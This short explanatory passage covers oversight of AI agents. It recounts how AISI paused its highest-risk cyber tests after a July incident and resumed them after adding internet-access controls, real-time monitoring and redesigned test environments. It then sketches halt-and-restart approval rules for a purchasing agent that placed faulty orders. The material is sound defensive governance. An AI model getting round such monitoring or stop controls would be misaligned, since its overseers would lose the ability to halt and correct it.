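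AISI's response to its July incident is a rare public example of an organisation stopping its own work with agents and setting conditions for restarting. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

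The base could set similar terms for its purchasing agent. The clerk on duty could halt all four agents without asking anyone, but restarting them would require approval from a named finance officer who had not built them. The officer would first need to know what caused the faulty orders and see testers carry out all five steps of the stop on the corrected version.
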